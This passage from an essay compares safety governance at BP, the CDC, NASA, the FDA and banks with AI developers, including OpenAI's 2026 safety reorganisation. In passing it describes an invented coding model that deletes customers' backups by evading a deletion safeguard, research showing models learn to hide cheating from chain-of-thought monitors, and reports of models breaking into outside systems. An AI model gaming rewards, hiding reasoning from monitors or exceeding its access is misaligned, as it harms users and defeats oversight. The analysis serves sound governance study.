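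An AI developer would make the same mistake if it took a falling rate of harmful answers to customers as evidence that it runs dangerous tests safely. That rate only measures the model's answers to customers. To learn how safely it runs tests, the developer would have to measure, for example, how often staff answer alerts in time or how many tests run without monitoring. A head of operations would need those figures to do the job, whereas a research manager could work for years without them.

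BP also lacked central authority over process safety. It employed many process safety staff at different levels, but Baker and colleagues found no designated, high-ranking leader for process safety in the refining business. Head office gave refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety, and those managers changed often. BP combined the refineries' figures in its formal reports to the division above them, so those reports no longer showed how each site was doing. Its auditors concentrated on legal compliance, and some faults appeared in repeated audits.

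Head office did, however, send the refineries so many well-meant initiatives that, in the panel's view, they overloaded staff and may have weakened process safety. A central safety leader who mainly issued more initiatives would have made this worse.

The panel's terms of reference kept it from investigating the cause of the explosion, so its findings can't establish that a senior process safety leader would have prevented it. The panel found a very open and trusting atmosphere at the Cherry Point refinery but not at Texas City, which had the same head office. This suggests that local management mattered a lot. Even so, the panel found serious weaknesses in process safety culture at all five sites, and weaknesses that widespread are hard to blame on individual refinery managers.

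Baker and colleagues wanted BP to hold executives and line managers accountable for process safety, and to give the refineries better coordinated specialist support. This closely resembles aviation's division of duties. It supports having a strong central leader for safety, but leaves the people who run each refinery responsible for its risks.

### Where safety specialists should report

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, developed the analysis of BP in several books, including *Failure to Learn* (2008) and *Organising for Safety* (2019). He argues that a company's structure shapes its culture, and that it matters a great deal who the safety specialists report to. If a process safety engineer reports to the refinery manager, the person who decides the engineer's pay and promotion also has production and cost targets to meet. This gives the engineer a reason to soften warnings and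 the manager a reason to set them aside.

Hopkins therefore wants the specialists at each site to report to more senior specialists, in a line leading to an executive directly under the chief executive. The site manager still receives their advice every day but no longer controls their careers. Bad news can then reach the top by another route, through people trained to understand it. BP adopted much of this after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in 2010. It created a central safety and operational risk division, whose staff worked inside the business units, reported outside them and had the right to intervene.

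Under Hopkins's argument, the people who monitor a training run at an AI developer would report to a head of safety or operations instead of the run's leader, who could still be responsible for the run. This is a milder separation than NASA's independent technical authority, which takes certain decisions away from the project.

Hopkins relies mainly on close studies of disasters, which can show how a reporting line weakened a particular warning but give little evidence of how many companies with the same reporting line never had a disaster. His reasoning about pay and promotion is plausible without such figures. It applies at least as strongly to AI developers, since a research leader may have a year's work depending on the run that a specialist wants to pause.

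### Anthrax and influenza at the CDC

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) resembles an AI laboratory more closely than a refinery does. Its scientists study dangerous things to protect people from them, and the research itself can cause harm. In 2014 the agency mishandled anthrax and influenza, although it employed some of the world's leading experts on both.

In June of that year, a scientist in the CDC's bioterrorism response laboratory prepared anthrax samples to test a faster method of identifying bacteria. The samples were going to laboratories that lacked the protection live anthrax requires, so the scientist treated them with a chemical to kill the bacteria. A small portion on a growth plate showed no growth after 24 hours, and the rest went to the other laboratories. A week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on the plate.

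The CDC announced that up to 75 of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. None fell ill. The agency later judged exposure extremely unlikely, because the samples that left the laboratory had spent much longer in the chemical than the portion on the plate.

The CDC's own inquiry, published that July, identified the lack of an approved, written study plan as the overriding factor. No senior scientist had reviewed the design of the experiment. The laboratory had no standard procedure to make sure that all such samples were dead before they left. Its staff had used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked, and they did not know the published research on killing anthrax well enough. They were experts on the bacterium, but the laboratory's routine did not require them to check whether their expertise covered this task.

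Earlier in the year, a CDC influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a relatively mild bird flu virus with the far deadlier H5N1. In March it sent the mixture to poultry researchers at the US Department of Agriculture. Investigators found that a scientist there had spent 51 minutes on work that should have taken at least 90. The poultry researchers told the laboratory about the contamination on 23 May. Nobody was infected, but the news took more than six weeks to reach the CDC's senior leaders.

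AI developers face similar situations. Giving a model more tools or internet access based on a short test is like moving hazardous material to a less protected laboratory. A hurried engineer can skip steps in setting up a test environment, just as a hurried scientist can skip steps at the bench. Each case lacks a routine that somebody enforces, and more knowledge of the hazard would not provide one.

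After the two lapses, the CDC temporarily closed both laboratories and stopped shipments from its high-containment laboratories. It also made one official, Michael Bell, the single point of accountability for laboratory safety. In 2015 it created a permanent post for an associate director for laboratory science and safety, who reports to the agency's director. The CDC already had an office for safety and compliance before 2014, so the reform mainly added a senior person responsible for safety in all the laboratories, with direct access to the director.

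Bell's appointment at the CDC is the best precedent for a separate owner at a research organisation, although it is better evidence of what the CDC's leaders believed than of what works. In December 2014, five months after the appointment, staff moved the wrong samples out of an Ebola laboratory, and a technician in a less secure one may have handled live virus but stayed healthy. One lapse so soon after the change is weak evidence against it, but it shows that an appointment alone doesn't change procedures in dozens of laboratories.

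A sceptic could add that the CDC didn't need a new post to fix the main fault, because the heads of its laboratories could have required written study plans and read them. Supporters of a separate owner can reply that those heads had this power all along. They also had scientific work to direct, and no one above them had the specific job of checking for the plans.

### Whether operators could recognise a new hazard

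People who run a service learn to recognise failures they have seen or heard about. An AI model may fail in a way nobody has seen, and an operations team that knows little about research could watch it happen without understanding it. For example, an engineer used to server outages may not consider that a model is hiding its actions from the monitor.

Aviation has the same difficulty with new technology. The National Academies explain that airlines mostly analyse flight data by flagging readings outside preset bounds, such as an approach that is too fast. This can miss the problems of a new design. Flight recorders log fuel and engine settings that don't apply to electric engines. The bounds for a safe approach differ between aeroplanes and helicopters, and newer aircraft blur that distinction. Software is a particular worry because it keeps doing what its programmers specified, even where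 the specification was wrong or the circumstances have changed, whereas a mechanical part wears out or breaks.

Part of the reply is that operators can stop something without understanding it. The engineer in the coding example did so because the monitor counted the harm directly and the rule required him to act if still in doubt. This works for harm that people can see and count, but it would not catch a model that secretly copied customers' passwords unless someone had thought to look for that.

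For less visible hazards, operators need knowledge from the researchers. The National Academies recommend that those who design, test, maintain and operate aircraft record what later users will need to manage safety. Operators who know the designers' assumptions can monitor whether they hold, and a failed assumption should prompt a new risk analysis. In the coding example, the researchers could have sent a list of two assumptions with the update. The first was that real jobs resemble the simulated ones, and the second was that the model can destroy a backup only by issuing a deletion command. Sunday's losses disproved the second, and an engineer with the list might have noticed that same night.

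The anthrax lapse also shows that researchers can miss hazards in their own field. The CDC's specialists did so partly because they had not kept up with published work. A reviewer from outside the experiment might have known no more about anthrax, but could still have asked for evidence that the samples were dead.

The weak point in this reply is the handover. The National Academies describe how parts for the Boeing 737 Max 9 arrived damaged at the final assembly plant, where repairs involved removing critical bolts from a panel called a door plug. Knowledge about the bolts was lost between the supplier and the manufacturer. In 1996 a maintenance contractor gave the airline ValuJet 144 expired oxygen generators without proper safety caps, with labels that led the airline's workers to think they were empty. The generators started a fire on Flight 592, which crashed in the Everglades.

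Those handovers took place between companies, and colleagues at a single AI developer can talk to each other more easily. But an aircraft design may stay in service for decades, while a developer may update a model every few weeks, and each update can make the previous list of assumptions obsolete. A separate head of operations would therefore need researchers who stay involved after a release, join the night rota and help rewrite the alert rules. Research and operations become harder to separate as more researchers are needed for this work.

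## The case for keeping safety work inside research and product teams

A developer might do better to leave safety with the people who build the models if its operations team needs researchers on the night rota. Supporters of this arrangement, which they call integration, argue that builders know a model best and that training determines many of its risks before a separate department has anything to inspect. OpenAI gave similar reasons when it merged the leadership of its safety and research teams in July 2026.

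### Safety decisions during training

A model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and what the training rewards. In the invented coding example, the safeguard covered deletion commands, but the model lost backups by changing their retention period. The training team could instead have lowered the model's reward whenever a customer's backups went missing, whatever the cause. This would probably have made both kinds of loss rarer. A separate department could ask for such a change, but it would have to know about the training run beforehand.

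Training can also make a safety tool unreliable. Developers often monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and other OpenAI researchers tested the effect of training on this reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), using coding tasks where a model could cheat. When they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A separate safety department that first saw this model after training would read harmless-looking reasoning and could not easily recover the missing evidence.

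Fast release cycles make late involvement worse. If researchers finish a new version every four weeks and a separate safety department needs three weeks to study each one, its report arrives a week before the next version. Product teams then have good reason to consult the department as late as possible, or to describe a change as too small to review.

Integration should also help a company learn from use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. Staff who tried it internally saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to build new evaluations, improve the model's alignment and monitor whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. Companies with separate departments can do the same, as airlines do when they investigate incidents, but every handover between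 departments takes time and loses some detail.

Aviation's division of duties only partly supports this view, because line managers are responsible for the risks but work alongside a safety manager from outside the operation.

### OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI already had several safety groups. In *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a report from Elon Musk's legal battle with the company, OpenAI director Zico Kolter listed a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team, an alignment team that helps train models, and a model policy team that writes the specification of how models should behave.

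OpenAI had been moving some of this work closer to model development. In August 2025 it moved about 14 researchers who shape how its models treat people into a larger training group, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*. It also dissolved several earlier safety teams. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that chief executive Sam Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams in 2026 to concentrate on supply chains, data centres and raising capital.

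The largest change came in July, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo obtained by WIRED that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, announced that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the reorganisation as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

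In the memo, Chen said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which increased the demands on safety. He also told WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, as Engadget reports in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Chen was promising safety staff more influence in exchange for reporting through research. In his public statement, he didn't explain who would prevail if Jain wanted to delay a launch and Glaese did not.

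Reorganising can also disrupt safety work while it is under way. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation just as the company discovered that its models had broken into outside systems.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and worked on ways to contain them. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

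On 18 August, OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its preparedness team. A spokesperson told Engadget that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as head of safety (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). Engadget understood that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness but that nothing else about the team had changed. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's response to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

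In both accounts, senior staff lead the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether those leaders still form a team. For the separation debate, it matters more whether anyone has taken over Scandinaro's job of combining their findings. Jain manages all the leaders, but she also runs the rest of safety systems, so she has less time for that job than a full-time head of preparedness had.

CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, justified the restructuring as a way to bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". He also said that technical advances called for "more robust" safeguards. The *Financial Times* reported a second reason, that OpenAI was streamlining before selling shares to the public.

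In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described safety, security, alignment and capability as requirements that should advance together, each with its own standards. The interviewer asked why OpenAI had not used its models to look for holes in its own test environment before the Hugging Face breach. Brockman replied that the test did run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. He added that some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a much more secure sandbox early in the year.

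According to Brockman, OpenAI had always cared about security, and the later change was to bring the teams together operationally. Supporters of integration can take this as evidence that the teams had worked too separately. Supporters of a separate owner for operational safety can answer that OpenAI already had good engineers and good intentions, but no one whose specific job was to make sure every dangerous test used a secure environment.

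### Software teams that run what they build

Software companies had a similar argument about separating programmers from operations staff. Traditionally, programmers wrote a service and handed it to a separate department, which ran it and dealt with its failures. Programmers benefited from releasing changes quickly, but operations staff had reason to resist them because most changes risked an outage.

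At Amazon, the team that writes a service is also on call for it, so a programmer who releases a careless change may have to repair it at night or on a weekend. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, summed this up in a 2006 interview as "You build it, you run it." This approach became part of DevOps, a movement to bring development and operations together.

DORA, a Google research programme, has run large surveys of software teams for more than a decade. In its 2019 report, teams that needed approval from an outside board or senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. DORA found no evidence that a more formal approval process reduced the share of changes that failed. It recommended review by colleagues during development, backed by automated tests. These findings are the best quantitative support for the claim that requiring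 approval from outside the team adds delay without adding safety, although such surveys can't rule out that companies require more approvals from teams that are already struggling.

DORA's 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, is based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, about 90% of whom used AI at work. Teams that used AI more released software faster, but their releases were less stable. The report describes AI as amplifying an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. It also found that AI brought clearer benefits to organisations with good internal platforms, the shared tools for testing and releasing software that a specialist team often maintains. Teams that build and run their own services may therefore still depend on central specialists for the tools to run them well.

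Google runs many large services with separate specialists called site reliability engineers, who are software engineers reporting to their own managers instead of the product's. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones, Petoff and Murphy, 2016) describes how these engineers and the product's developers settle disputes over releases with an error budget. If both sides agree that a service should work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month (0.1% of 43,200 minutes). Developers may release changes until those minutes are used up. After that, they may release only urgent fixes until the service is reliable again. The reliability engineers can also hand a troublesome service back to its developers, who must then answer the alerts themselves.

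Both arrangements make builders face the consequences of unreliable software. They work well for failures that happen often, show up quickly and can be undone. An AI developer could set an error budget for lost backups, as the head of product did when she allowed three a day before someone had to act, but a monthly budget for its models breaking into other companies' systems would not be sensible. A break-in may also stay hidden for weeks, and restoring the previous version does not help the victim. DORA's results therefore apply more to ordinary product faults than to dangerous tests.

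### Approving drugs and monitoring them

Medicine is a closer parallel for rare and serious harm. At the US Food and Drug Administration, one office reviews new drugs for approval, and another monitors them for harm once patients are taking them. In 2004 the monitoring office could advise on a drug already on sale, but the approving office decided what to do.

That September, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which millions of people had taken, after a trial confirmed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a scientist in the monitoring office, told the US Senate that the agency had failed to protect the public. He argued that officials who had approved a drug had an interest in defending their decision. Two senators, Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd, proposed a separate centre within the agency to take charge of drugs already on the market.

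*The Future of Drug Safety*, a 2006 report by the US Institute of Medicine, recommended that a member of the Food and Drug Administration's monitoring office join the review team for each new drug, and that the monitoring and review offices have joint authority over safety decisions after approval. The institute wanted the agency to follow a drug's risks and benefits throughout its life. Reviewers know the evidence from the trials, while monitors learn what happens to patients who are older, sicker or taking other medicines. Separating the two offices completely would have made it harder to combine this knowledge.

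Joint authority differs from a merger because each office keeps its own staff and expertise. The monitors also no longer have to persuade the approvers as outside advisers. If the two offices disagree, they have to work it out or go to a common superior, which can delay an urgent decision.

An AI developer could copy this by placing someone who monitors models in use on the team that trains the next one, and requiring the monitoring and training groups to agree before a model with problems stays in service. The Institute's recommendation was based on expert judgement, without a comparison of agencies organised in different ways. It also concerned a public regulator, whose reviewers don't profit from the drugs they approve. Research leaders at an AI developer may own shares in the company and have built the model themselves, which would give them stronger reasons to defend it than a drug reviewer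 has to defend a drug.

### Who sees risks that cross subjects

Dividing catastrophic risks among subject leads makes someone who understands each risk responsible for it. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. This matters because a model's abilities can combine. Suppose the biology lead finds that a model can't help to make a dangerous virus without data that a laboratory keeps private. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that the same model can break into poorly protected laboratories, but judges the likely damage to be modest. Each assessment is reasonable by itself, but the model could steal the data that the biology lead assumed it would lack.

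At OpenAI, either Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could notice this. Jain manages all the subject leads, and the group reviews their reports on models that cross a capability threshold. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* describes an earlier change of leadership at Preparedness, when OpenAI said it had brought all governance together under the Safety Advisory Group. But the group relies on the leads' reports, and neither lead in the example has a reason to mention the other's subject, so someone has to look for such combinations before the reports are final. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that OpenAI has not said who now signs off on capability assessments.

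The same article gives reason to doubt that a dedicated team would have been enough. Brockman acknowledged in August that OpenAI had underestimated its models' cybersecurity capabilities. The breach that exposed this took place weeks before the reported change to Preparedness, when the company still had a dedicated team with its own head. The new structure therefore didn't cause the mistake, though this doesn't show that subject leads would have made a better estimate.

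### Whether a research leader can judge when to stop

Glaese's title makes her responsible for both research progress and safety. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary on the July changes, emphasizes this structure rather than the number of people who have left. Safety teams report to Glaese, and she reports to the chief research officer, so a disagreement can pass through two research executives before it reaches anyone else.

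A conscientious leader could still misjudge when to stop, because ignoring a warning about a rare incident usually has no bad result. Suppose each warning carries a 1% chance of a serious incident, and each pause takes two weeks. A leader who ignores 30 warnings has about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of no incident. In that case, colleagues would see that the leader had avoided more than a year of delays without any apparent harm. The leader might sincerely come to believe that the warnings meant little.

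Supporters of integration reply that a separate safety officer, who is blamed for accidents but never for delay, may stop too much work, including research that would make later models safer. Researchers then learn to avoid asking for approval. A leader responsible for both research and safety can weigh the risk of an accident against the harm of delay, and can also change an experiment so that it no longer needs to be stopped.

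They can also point to OpenAI, which after the merger paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many training and test jobs for its Astra model were waiting to move to more secure systems. The company acknowledged great cost and delay to its research. An organisation led by researchers can evidently stop valuable work. But OpenAI did so after its models had attacked another company, when the danger was obvious. Most warnings are weaker, and a leader under pressure to make progress can more easily dismiss them.

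The head of safety's veto under OpenAI's September training guidelines partly addresses the objection. But under the reporting line announced in July, her own manager might want to continue the work she vetoes. The Institute of Medicine's joint authority avoided this problem because neither office managed the other.

Under the arrangement that the EU's Code of Practice presumes to be sufficient, Glaese could be responsible for the risks of research but could not also monitor the people responsible for risks. OpenAI would have to give the monitoring role to someone outside research or justify a different arrangement.

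## The case for independent checking

A head of safety whose manager wants a training run to continue would face the same difficulty in an operations department if its head had promised a release date. Supporters of independent checking therefore care more about who checks safety work than about which department does it. They would let a research leader run dangerous tests and take responsibility for them, as long as the people who judge whether the tests are safe do not depend on that leader.

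Checkers also need their own access to the evidence. Even a reviewer with a secure job cannot find what the research leader left out of her report without seeing that evidence.

### The three lines model

Many large companies organise their checks using the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2022) explains how AI developers could adopt the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2020.

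The first line consists of the people who do the work and are responsible for its risks. In the coding assistant example, it includes the researchers, engineers and head of product, who look for hazards, choose safeguards and decide how much risk to accept. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for these risks between executives, because doing so can dilute that responsibility.

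The second line supports and challenges these people. It usually consists of risk, legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer leading the risk team. They could help the head of product write the alert rule and ask why she tolerates three vanished backups a day. She would have to answer them, but she would still make the decision.

Internal auditors are the third line. They test whether everyone else is doing their job, and they report to the board. An auditor might pick fifty night-time alerts from the past quarter, find out how long each went unanswered, and check whether the risk team had noticed the slow responses.

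Only the auditors are independent of management. The chief risk officer works for the chief executive, although Schuett adds a reporting line to the board's risk committee.

The right place for safety researchers is less clear. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) places the research team in the first line and the technical safety team in the second, alongside risk, legal and security staff. Schuett thinks companies should probably avoid giving technical safety teams a second-line role, because these teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management.

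Whether a safety team counts as an independent checker should depend on what the team does. It could reasonably challenge a product it had no part in building, but not a safeguard it built itself.

### Whether three lines leave nobody in charge

Banks adopted the model widely after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said their company used it. But in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security and blurred responsibility, and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue.

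Schuett quotes a common form of the complaint, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A head of product who knows two other groups will look at her update may check it less carefully. The risk team may assume she knows her product, and the auditors may assume the risk team would have reported any problem. Other critics add that risk staff often lack the skills to question specialists, and may not realise they see only what the specialists choose to show them.

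This last problem can cancel most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose the product team and the risk team each miss one hazard in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one hazard in a hundred gets past both. But if the risk team relies entirely on the product team's report, it will miss every hazard the report omits, so at least one in ten still gets through.

Schuett replies that these faults are reasons to improve the model rather than reject it. The model gives each risk an owner and makes everyone else an adviser or a checker, so it should expose a risk that two teams each thought the other was handling. He accepts that some work will overlap, but thinks this is justified for catastrophic risks.

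To counter the diffusion of responsibility, British regulators have required banks since 2016 to state which senior manager is responsible for each area, and they can act against that person for failing to take reasonable steps. An AI developer could likewise name the senior manager responsible for the night rota or the test environment. This would make it harder for managers to blame one another, but the risk team would still need its own access to the logs.

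Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, but there is some evidence for internal audit. In a survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Perceived risk is a weak measure, since an audit may reassure managers without making anything safer.

### What internal auditors would do at an AI developer

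Most board directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes giving directors a second source, a head of internal audit who would tell them how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

Schuett points out that the people who build a model often run the evaluations during its training and have reasons to play down a worrying result. Auditors could examine how they chose the tests and challenge their reading of the results. Auditors could also check whether a company follows its safety framework when doing so would mean an expensive pause. Employees could take concerns to the auditors rather than to management or someone outside the company.

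Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a chief audit executive who would report directly to the board and propose an audit plan for its approval. They favour keeping this executive inside the company and hiring outside specialists for particular audits. The specialists would add expertise and credibility, while the company could limit who sees its most sensitive material.

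Audits can cover the model itself, the systems around it or the company's governance. Most operational safety management concerns these systems, which include access controls, monitoring and incident response. Auditors can use established cybersecurity methods to check them, and the findings stay valid longer than findings about a model. Governance audits are cheaper, but they can miss that a company has not put its documented controls into practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

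The conclusions an auditor can reach depend on what the company lets them see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence, which the table applies to the invented coding assistant.

| Evidence | Example | What an auditor could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The chart of who approves updates and who supervises the night rota | Whether anyone has the authority to withdraw an update |
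| Procedural | The written alert rule, with its thirty-minute limit | Whether the rule would catch the harm if staff followed it |
| Operational | Interviews with engineers and records of past alerts | Whether staff follow the rule at night |
| Technical | Monitoring logs and evaluation results | Whether the monitor counts every vanished backup |

Operational evidence matters because staff may ignore good written procedures, as audits at Boeing revealed. Technical evidence is the most dangerous to share because in some audits it includes the model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues suggest supervised rooms, time limits and records of everything an auditor opens. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance.

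Both proposals acknowledge that auditing takes time from the people being audited and can delay releases. Senior managers often influence formally independent auditors through informal means. Few people know both auditing and AI, and a company that recruits auditors from its own safety team may have them review controls they recently designed. Gomez and colleagues would require a cooling-off period before these recruits audit their former work.

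Speed is a harder limit. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, so if a developer updates a model every four weeks, an audit examines one version in thirteen. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Auditors can therefore discover that engineers have been answering alerts too slowly, but they can't decide whether a running test should continue.

### What developers have promised

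In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria and gives risk governance a quarter of the total weight. Each score runs from 0%, if the framework does not mention a practice, to 100%, if it meets the highest standard. Tentative commitments ("we may consider") score lower than firm ones ("we will"). One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

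The median score for governance was 20%. Anthropic had the highest, at 49%, followed by G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. These are the scores of six companies on four forms of oversight:

| Company | Board-level risk oversight | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
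| G42 | 10% or less | 25% | 25% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, meaning that they had not publicly promised to use internal auditors on the risks their frameworks cover. They may still have auditors. Meta and Amazon both scored zero, yet Schuett noted in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have an internal audit function, which often neglected AI's risks to society.

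A company that matched the best promise any of the twelve companies had made on each governance criterion would score 75%. The gap between this best-case score and the median was wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy risk committees and auditors from older industries, but that good methods for measuring AI risks may not exist yet.

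The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which is also SaferAI's work. Under it, a chief risk officer must not make the risky decisions, and internal auditors report to the board's audit committee. The scores therefore measure how closely a company's promises match the framework, not whether companies that follow it are safer. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which received the top score for external audit.

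Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was a decision-maker or an adviser, but still gave the company 75% for having the role. The post would not count as independent by Campos and colleagues' standard, because the officer helps approve releases.

Some of the scores are out of date. A 2026 revision of the paper still assesses Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and the scores do not reflect OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines.

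### The missing images of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell from it how much damage the foam had done. They tried three times to have the US military photograph the shuttle in orbit.

One request for images went through the engineering department instead of the shuttle programme's chain of command, and managers took it for a wish rather than an urgent need. The manager who chaired the mission team asked who required the images, found nobody who would say they did, and ended the inquiries to the military. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

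According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers in effect expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, and the engineers needed the images to prove it. In an analysis for the board, NASA later concluded that a rescue by a second shuttle would have been challenging but feasible if managers had understood the damage early enough.

NASA had safety staff whose job was to speak up in such a case. The agency told the board in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the report's chapter on *The Accident's Organizational Causes* contradicts this. Safety staff in the shuttle programme had failed to assess anomalies adequately and often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. They attended meetings about the foam but did not press the engineers' concerns.

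NASA's shuttle safety staff had separate job titles and even separate offices, but they depended on the programme they oversaw for money. The programme therefore decided what they could investigate, and they could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. An AI developer would repeat this arrangement if its safety reviewers had to ask the leader of a training run for the computing time to test her model.

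Money was only part of the problem. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see these strikes as a maintenance issue. Independent reviewers who shared that belief might not have asked for images either, though they would have had less to lose by asking.

### An authority that owns the rules

The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by aviation journalist Graham Warwick, explained that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

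The authority would act before a launch, whereas internal auditors mostly review past decisions. Programme managers would still run the shuttle. At an AI developer, such an authority might be responsible for the rule that dangerous tests run without internet access. A research leader who wanted an exception would have to apply to the authority, which would lose nothing if her test started a week late.

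NASA asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyse how its new authority might fail. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) begins with four general risks: the authority could approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had too little effect. The team applied these to each part of NASA involved in safety decisions and listed about 250 specific risks.

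To find out which ones mattered most, the team built a system dynamics model, a set of equations describing how quantities such as budgets, staff skills and launch rates affect one another over time. It had nine linked parts, including the technical authority, launch rate, safety resources and how successful the programme appeared to its managers. In the model, successful launches raise expectations and the pressure to launch more often. They also make managers complacent, so safety work shrinks. Accidents may not follow for years, and in the meantime the cuts seem harmless.

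An early version of the model represented the authority only as better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety decision-makers. Risk fell considerably, but the team had built much of that result into its assumptions. In the fuller version, the authority's credibility and effectiveness could grow or decline.

The team ran this version 200 times, randomly varying its assumptions about the authority by up to 30%. In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority stayed effective and kept risk down for a long time, but it still slowly weakened. After years of success, managers came to see safety as a solved problem and moved money and skilled people elsewhere, so the quality of the safety analysis fell.

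In the remaining runs, the authority gained influence quickly and then lost it. Incidents increased and managers put more resources into safety, but by then the authority had too little credibility to use them well. It approved more and more waivers to keep the shuttle flying. The number of waivers was a poor warning sign because it rose only after risk had risen. The number of incidents under investigation rose at about the same time as the risk.

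The three-in-four success rate in these runs depends on the ranges the team chose, so it isn't an estimate of a real authority's chance of success. But the runs do show a plausible way for independence to decay without anyone deciding to abolish it. A developer could guard against this by fixing the authority's budget for several years, so that a quiet year doesn't become a reason to cut it.

The same research group later modelled NASA's development of new spacecraft, drawing on interviews with 44 employees. In Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, giving safety staff more influence over decisions greatly improved safety but slightly raised costs and lengthened the schedule. Making safety activities a higher priority reduced costs, because good safety advice early in the design avoided later rework. These results come from a model,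 but they give a reason to doubt that strong checkers must always slow a project down.

### Independent and still involved

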